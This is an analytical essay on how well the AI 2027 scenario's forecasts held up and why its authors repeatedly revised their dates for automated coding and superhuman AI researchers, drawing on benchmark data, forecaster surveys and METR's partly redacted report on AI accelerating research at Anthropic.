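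FutureSearch's forecasters, who had contributed the most cautious estimates to the original timelines forecast, found the parallels between AI 2027 and real events unnerving. In the story, the government helps to sideline people at OpenBrain who are sympathetic to AI safety. In February 2026 the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop certain restrictions, and a judge later blocked the designation. In both cases officials treated concern about safety as disloyalty, though OpenBrain gets on well with the government and Anthropic was fighting it in court. The update's writer admitted having no way to measure how many details were right, noted that China had played almost no part so far, and moved a forecast of 2032 for a Superhuman Coder forward by just one year.

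### A baseline from 421 forecasters

A grade of 65% is easier to interpret when we know how well other people did. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress in 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they shared much of the AI 2027 team's outlook. The last column below is the actual change divided by the change the median respondent expected.

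| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
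| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

On average, the five benchmarks rose 15% more than the respondents expected, although both the respondents and the AI 2027 team overestimated progress on SWE-bench. The AI 2027 team forecast revenue much more accurately, but it was forecasting one company instead of three, wrote several months later and, unlike the respondents, did not start from an outdated figure. The respondents put the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level at 60% for hacking, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The respondents' Brier score on these three forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

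People who held similar views but had not written a scenario forecast benchmarks well, and the AI 2027 team gained no obvious advantage from writing a detailed story on the few questions that overlap. More importantly, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades and disagrees with Lifland mainly about how much a high score reveals.

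### The August regrade

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. They calculated that at 75%, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027.

Some of the rise from 65% was real, since revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had caught up. But the authors had also changed the list of items. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the very slow SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on pace. They also split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models, and did not grade the computing power of the leading Chinese company because they knew too little about it. Each change is defensible, since an old prediction is weak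 evidence of the current pace. But nobody can tell how much of the increase came from faster progress, because the authors did not grade the old list in August or the new list in February.

The authors' biggest error was their forecast of public concern about AI. The poll they used had not moved, but AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. A reader replied that AI probably seemed more prominent to them because they mix with people who follow it. Another suggestion was to leave public concern out of the average, since voters' worry does not make AI advance faster. That is a good argument, but the authors could have made it before they knew the prediction had failed.

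They thought the descriptive predictions in the early 2026 chapter, about automated coding, had held up very well. The mid-2026 chapter had not held up, because there was no sign that the Chinese government was merging the country's AI projects or pouring resources into computing power. They also doubted that leading American companies had become as secure as the story describes.

### Who should do the grading

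The AI 2027 team chose the items, estimated several of the outcomes and decided how to average them. There is little sign that they used this freedom to improve their score. They picked the less favourable average in February, kept the harsh grade for uplift, and published a spreadsheet that others could check. A larger risk is that people who believe in a story will look for the events it contains and overlook the ones it leaves out. The missing grade for private models, which a reader caught, was a small example of this.

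A fairer procedure would be to agree on the 2027 list now. The authors could choose half of the items and a critic such as Harms or Narayanan the other half. Both sides would fix the weights and data sources in advance, and someone else would calculate the result. Uplift would need an outside estimate, or its grade would again depend on the authors' opinion.

### Speed along a path, or the path itself

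Even a perfect grader would have trouble with the pace multiplier, because it assumes the world is following the scenario's path and measures only how fast. The authors said that one should first check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they have no numerical measure for that.

Suppose a rival forecaster expects AI to keep improving at its present rate until it doubles the speed of research, and then to stall because new ideas and real-world data run short. Through 2026, a multiplier of 65%, or of 100%, could fit that forecast and AI 2027 equally well, but dividing 21 months by the multiplier would give a date for a takeoff that the rival does not expect. The authors partly accept this, having guessed in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

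The separate multipliers are more informative than their average. If events were following the scenario at a uniformly slower speed, the multipliers should all be similar, but in February they ranged from 17% for uplift to 104% for time horizons. One reader found this gap odd, since AI that can handle longer coding tasks ought to speed up coding. The revised starting point explains much of it. Neither that revision nor any single change of speed explains the opposite gap that had opened by November, when AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario but the time horizons of public models were well short of the three working weeks that a typical run had predicted for December.

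Companies' internal models may have much longer time horizons than public ones, or METR's new tasks may be harder in ways that make horizons look short. METR may also have overestimated how much AI accelerates research. If none of these explanations is right, AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to work alone for weeks, which would be a different path from the one in AI 2027. On its next visit to a company, METR could help settle this by both estimating the acceleration and measuring the best internal model's time horizon on the same tasks it uses for public models.

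## How the AI 2027 authors revised their forecasts, and why

The AI 2027 team has changed its forecasts repeatedly since April 2025. The dates moved later during 2025, mainly because the team corrected its first model and then replaced it. They moved earlier during 2026, mainly because AI improved faster than the replacement had predicted. By November the team expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, as in the original story.

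### The medians in order

AGI in this table means Top-Expert-Dominating AI or, in the earliest entries, something close to it.

| Date | SC | AC | SAR | AGI | Cause the authors gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030 | | | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 | (First publication) |
| July 2025 | | | | Lifland 2033 | Corrected errors, and METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
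| August 2025 | | | | Kokotajlo end of 2029 | Better models, and slightly slower progress than expected |
| November 2025 | | | | Lifland 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early to mid-2032 | | Jurkovic end of 2029, Lifland start of 2035 | New model |
| April 2026 | | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | | Kokotajlo and Lifland each about 1.5 years sooner | New data, and Kokotajlo's new judgement of what AC requires |
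| August 2026 | | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo end of 2028, Lifland about 2030 | | New methods and data |
| November 2026 | | | All 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | New data, above all METR's report on Anthropic |

The authors switched from forecasting a superhuman coder (SC) to an automated coder (AC) when they changed models, and in November they concentrated on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). This change of milestone makes the last revision larger than it looks. In August Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, and three months later Kokotajlo expected SAR, a harder milestone, by about the same time.

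### The model that added three to five years

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, works in three stages and tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by gains in efficiency.

In the first stage, the model extends METR's time horizon to the length the forecaster thinks AC requires. It adjusts for AI's help with research, for slower growth in chips and staff, and for the possibility that each doubling gets easier. In the second stage, AI already does the coding, and progress depends mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with SAR, when AI's taste matches that of the company's best researcher. In the third stage, AI improves itself.

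How fast the third stage goes depends on two opposing effects. Ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. But each improvement gives the AI better research taste, so it learns more from every experiment. Suppose each doubling of ability takes twice as much research as the one before, while the AI becomes 2.5 times as productive. The next doubling then takes 2/2.5, or 80%, of the time. If the first takes four months, all later doublings together would take only 16 more (4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 in total), though something else would eventually set a limit. If the AI becomes only 1.6 times as productive, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, and progress keeps slowing until the company gets more chips.

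The old model's median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 or 2028, depending on the method, and the new model's was 2032. The authors attributed much of the difference to smaller speed-ups from AI before it fully automates coding. They also said that improvements in modelling had changed their views more than all the new evidence since AI 2027 came out. So the original date had depended heavily on how they built the model, as titotal had argued.

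Both main authors then adjusted the model's results. Lifland moved his median for AC from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He put AGI about 1.5 years earlier than the model did, because the model leaves out AI's help with making hardware and with the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that AC could not be more than five years away, but he thought it was probably wrong where it conflicted with the model, and he mostly followed the model.

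### A modal year compared with a median

The Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent reported the later dates but compared the old modal year with the new medians, which exaggerated the change, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. The AI Futures Project published a clarification in January 2026.

At publication, Kokotajlo's modal year was 2027, but his median was already 2028. By August 2025 his median was the end of 2029. Comparing 2027 with the end of 2029 suggests a delay of nearly three years, but the median moved by only one to two years. The model's website added to the confusion by showing results from Lifland's settings, which gave later dates than Kokotajlo's. Comparing Kokotajlo's modal year with Lifland's median therefore mixed two people's forecasts as well as two statistics. The group later made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

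The summary describes the real changes as gradual rather than dramatic. That is fair for Kokotajlo but less so for Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2035 in seven months.

### Faster coding agents in early 2026

Three months later the group moved its forecast dates about 18 months earlier. It had switched to METR's new version of the time horizon and added three new models, which continued the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for AC from three years to one.

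A rough calculation can separate the effect of the new data from that of the new judgement. The longest 80% horizon that spring was about 1.5 hours, and reaching the earlier requirement of three working years, or 6,000 hours, would take about 12 doublings. That is 66 months at 5.5 months per doubling, or 48 months at 4. Lowering the requirement to one year removes about 1.6 doublings, or another 6 months. The real model is more complicated, but this suggests that faster measured growth shortened the forecast about three times as much as the lower requirement did.

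The authors also gave some weight to AI company researchers who kept saying that automated research was near. They argued that if nobody at these companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so it must be evidence for AC by 2029 that some do expect it. The logic is sound, but the evidence is weak because companies that employ thousands of enthusiasts would almost certainly include some who expected AC by 2029, whether or not it was coming.

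### Three methods that agreed

In August the group added two ways to estimate when AC will arrive, because nobody knew what time horizon AC required. One extends the trend in coding uplift, and the other extends the leading company's revenue using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year.

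Suppose, for illustration, that AC corresponds to annual revenue of $1 trillion and the leading company earns $50 billion. Its revenue must grow 20-fold, which would take 1.3 years if it grew tenfold a year. The authors expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as their central range. At sixfold a year, it would take about 1.7 years. The $1 trillion threshold is the weak point, because revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

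Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizon all gave similar dates for AC under Kokotajlo's settings. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues called this somewhat encouraging, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. But Kokotajlo had chosen the settings for all three forecasts, and all three used the same model of how research speeds up. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they had tried not to look at results while choosing settings. Lifland, however, had looked at the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his.

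Brendan Halstead, who was publishing a forecast with the group for the first time, listed factors the forecasting model left out. One was research taste as an early sign of automated coding. Preliminary tests by P-Zero Research had found that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research tasks with checkable answers, and Halstead thought this was a reason to expect automated coding sooner too. On balance, though, Halstead lowered the chance of AC by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

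### METR's report on Anthropic

The evidence behind the November revision came from the 11 weeks METR spent inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and the public report centres on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the scores included three internal models better than any available to the public. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR was confident that faster growth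 in training compute was not the cause. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Staff told METR that AI was helping mostly as an assistant rather than by doing research on its own, though METR saw signs that this might soon change. METR found no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

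Anthropic had committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI doubled the pace of research. In its public report in August, it denied having reached that point. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, but Anthropic thought it could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

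### From a doubling to 1.7

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. A simple calculation gives the same answer. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Adding this to the old rate of 1 gives about 1.7. The table applies the same calculation to METR's other reported figures.

| Pace compared with before | Where the figure comes from | Pace with only AI's 80% share of the increase |
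|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest result under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 |
| 1.3 | Low end of what would not surprise METR | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | Including models from all developers | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 1.7 |
| 3 | High end of what would not surprise METR | 2.6 |

The 1.4 matters most here, and METR offered two explanations for why it is so much lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, AI's contribution is about 1.3. According to Zvi, that is the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, so it would not be very surprising.

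If overall progress really is 1.7 times as fast, that is a large effect, because AI does not speed up every source of progress. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, and that accounts for half of the total, as in the original timelines model, then algorithms must be improving 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI, since 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7. Researchers also need chips for experiments, so extra labour brings diminishing returns. If the speed of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, a 2.4-fold speed-up takes nearly six times as much labour. Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up overall progress much less.

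Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. How much METR's estimate should change anyone's mind depends on how reliable it is. Suppose METR was four times as likely to report what it did if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was lower. Someone who had fully believed the model would then raise the probability from 4% to only about 14% (prior odds of 1 to 24 become 1 to 6). Reaching even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 24, which is high for an estimate that METR itself called highly uncertain.

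The authors could reply that they had never fully believed the model and had other evidence of acceleration. Six weeks earlier, as Zvi points out, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Zvi's own view had changed much less in November, and he thought people now making large changes should have made them sooner.

### The new forecast for SAR

The authors used several methods to estimate a date for SAR.

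| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress until AI's research taste is high enough | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 |
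| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so if progress there is unusual or mismeasured, many of them will be wrong at once. Staff reports give the latest date, even though staff probably exaggerate their uplift. However, progress on the last part of the path to SAR may be faster than exponential, and the first four methods also leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research.

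The last method's February date comes from a small and unusual group of runs, since fewer than one in 25 runs of the model's most aggressive version had a speed-up that large. If 1.7 is right and the model rarely produces it because its structure is wrong, these runs may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and predict later progress poorly. When the authors kept only the runs that also matched a speed-up of 1.2 in May, they got a later date, because this implied that the speed-up had been growing more slowly.

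The final forecast was less extreme than February's. All the authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 between 35% and 65%. They published quickly, said the modelling might contain errors, and asked for corrections. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50% and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

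### What the model got wrong

The authors considered both different settings and changes to the model's structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. In the typical run that matched METR's estimate, AI's research taste already equalled that of a median researcher in September 2026. The model may therefore have underestimated how early AI would help choose and interpret experiments, which would fit the test results that Halstead had mentioned in August.

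Alternatively, uplift may rise faster with general ability than the model assumed. The authors inferred that each extra ECI point must recently have been adding a larger factor of uplift than the point before. If better taste is the cause, AI companies should be getting more progress from each experiment, whereas if AI is mainly saving labour, they should be running many more experiments without learning more from each one. METR collected data on efficiency and on the use of AI agents, and may already know which explanation is closer to the truth.

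A third possibility is that the model was roughly right and METR's figure is too high. METR acknowledged that it might have underweighted other causes of faster progress, the index's focus on checkable tasks, or reasons Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. It listed as many reasons the figure might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen further very recently.

### FutureSearch's more cautious forecast

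FutureSearch's forecasters had studied the original models in 2025 and put the median for SC at 2032. They expected a later date than the authors did because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives at the AI companies, and government intervention. By January 2026 the authors had moved towards this forecast, and Lifland's median for AC was also 2032. The authors then moved away from it again. FutureSearch moved only to 2031 in April, though its forecaster had begun to doubt that these obstacles would slow development so much.

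The two groups were forecasting slightly different things. The original timelines forecast assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, while FutureSearch counted government intervention as a reason for delay. If FutureSearch had given a 30% chance to a slowdown lasting several years, part of the gap between the forecasts would have reflected expectations about politics, and evidence about time horizons could not have closed that part.

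METR's report is most relevant to the first reason, because METR found no strong sign that a shortage of chips for experiments would soon slow Anthropic down. This is only limited evidence against FutureSearch's date, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. The commercial argument is also weaker than in 2025. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year while its research accelerated, so serving customers had evidently not stopped it from improving its models.

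### Whether the critics were right

Criticism from Peter Johnson and titotal moved the median of one of the original methods from August 2027 to November 2029. If SAR arrives in 2027, that correction will have made the forecast less accurate.

The formula that titotal showed to be faulty already illustrates this, since it predicted the quantity that METR later estimated. Suppose again that SC was 60 months of progress away in spring 2025, at the 2024 pace, and that half of progress comes from algorithms. With Lifland's central estimates, the faulty published formula has AI raising the overall pace to 1.7 after about 18 months, in autumn 2026. The corrected formula gets there after about 30 months, in autumn 2027. METR's estimate was for October 2026, so the faulty formula came closer.

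The faulty formula came closer by luck. Nobody had chosen it for a reason, and it also implied that AI had been slowing research down in 2022. The critics were right to report the error and the authors to fix it, because a forecaster who keeps a known error for its attractive answer is no longer using the model.

The critics were not wrong about the world either. titotal declined to give a date, and Johnson's suggestions were about whether the authors' date followed from their assumptions. The forecasts that now look too late came from people who gave a date, including FutureSearch and the authors themselves in December 2025. Lifland had twice said he was glad to have put SC in 2030 rather than accept the old model's December 2028, and had concluded that he should allow extra time for unknown mistakes. If SAR comes in 2027, the unknown mistakes had instead made even December 2028 too late.

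Whether a superhuman coder (SC) arrives by the end of 2027 will not be strong evidence about the old model either. The uncorrected time-horizon method gave about a 55% chance of SC by then, and the corrected one about 30%. SC arriving by then would favour the uncorrected version by a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 to 1, and its not arriving would favour the corrected version by about 1.6 to 1.

### If somebody slows down

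The group's forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, but the authors have not always agreed on that condition. Until August their documentation implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, but some of them were assuming there would be none. In August they settled on forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. In November they instead assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Delaying a training run by six weeks for safety tests would break the August condition but probably not the November one.

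This may matter soon, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve AI more slowly, and Anthropic has committed to "pacing the frontier". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Amodei made the call while METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up. If SAR has not arrived by the end of 2027, supporters of the forecast could say that pacing delayed it, and critics could say that little pacing took place.

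Voiding the forecast whenever someone slows down also biases the record. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the technology allows SAR in 2027. If it does, there is a 50% chance that alarming results lead companies to slow down before SAR arrives. If it does not, the chance of a slowdown is only 10%. SAR then arrives in 30% of all cases, and in another 36% there is neither SAR nor a slowdown. Graders can count only these two groups, and SAR arrives in just 45% of them (30/66), so a forecaster who correctly said 60% will look overconfident.

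The chance of SAR would be 60% if everyone were prevented from slowing down, and it is 45% given that nobody happens to slow down. The authors intend their forecast to mean the first, but outsiders can grade only the second. The authors could publish both, along with a list of what would count as a substantial slowdown. For example, they might count any period of at least three months in which the leading company publicly stops training more capable models. They might then extend the deadline by the same length instead of voiding the forecast.

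### Evidence that outsiders cannot read

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted it. The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and METR's team disagreed about it.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it and so increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company preparing to sell shares, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions were made for safety and which for commercial reasons.

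METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free use of Anthropic's models and depends on companies for access. Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. In this case METR did publish unwelcome findings, including that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. Publishing them is some evidence of independence, but it does not show whether METR interpreted the hidden data correctly.

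The secrecy also makes agreement among forecasters less informative. Kokotajlo, Lifland and others became more alarmed within days of one another, but they were largely responding to the same report, so an error by METR would affect all their forecasts.

Outsiders can still test parts of the report. If Anthropic releases the three internal models, anyone can run public benchmarks on them to see whether the steeper trend is real. Anthropic has also promised its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. The 80% share that METR attributed to AI is harder to check, because it depends most on evidence the public has not seen. METR and Anthropic could deposit the full report with a third party and agree to publish it in two years, when the commercial secrets will be worth much less. Until then, a second team could read the same evidence and write down its own estimate before learning METR's.
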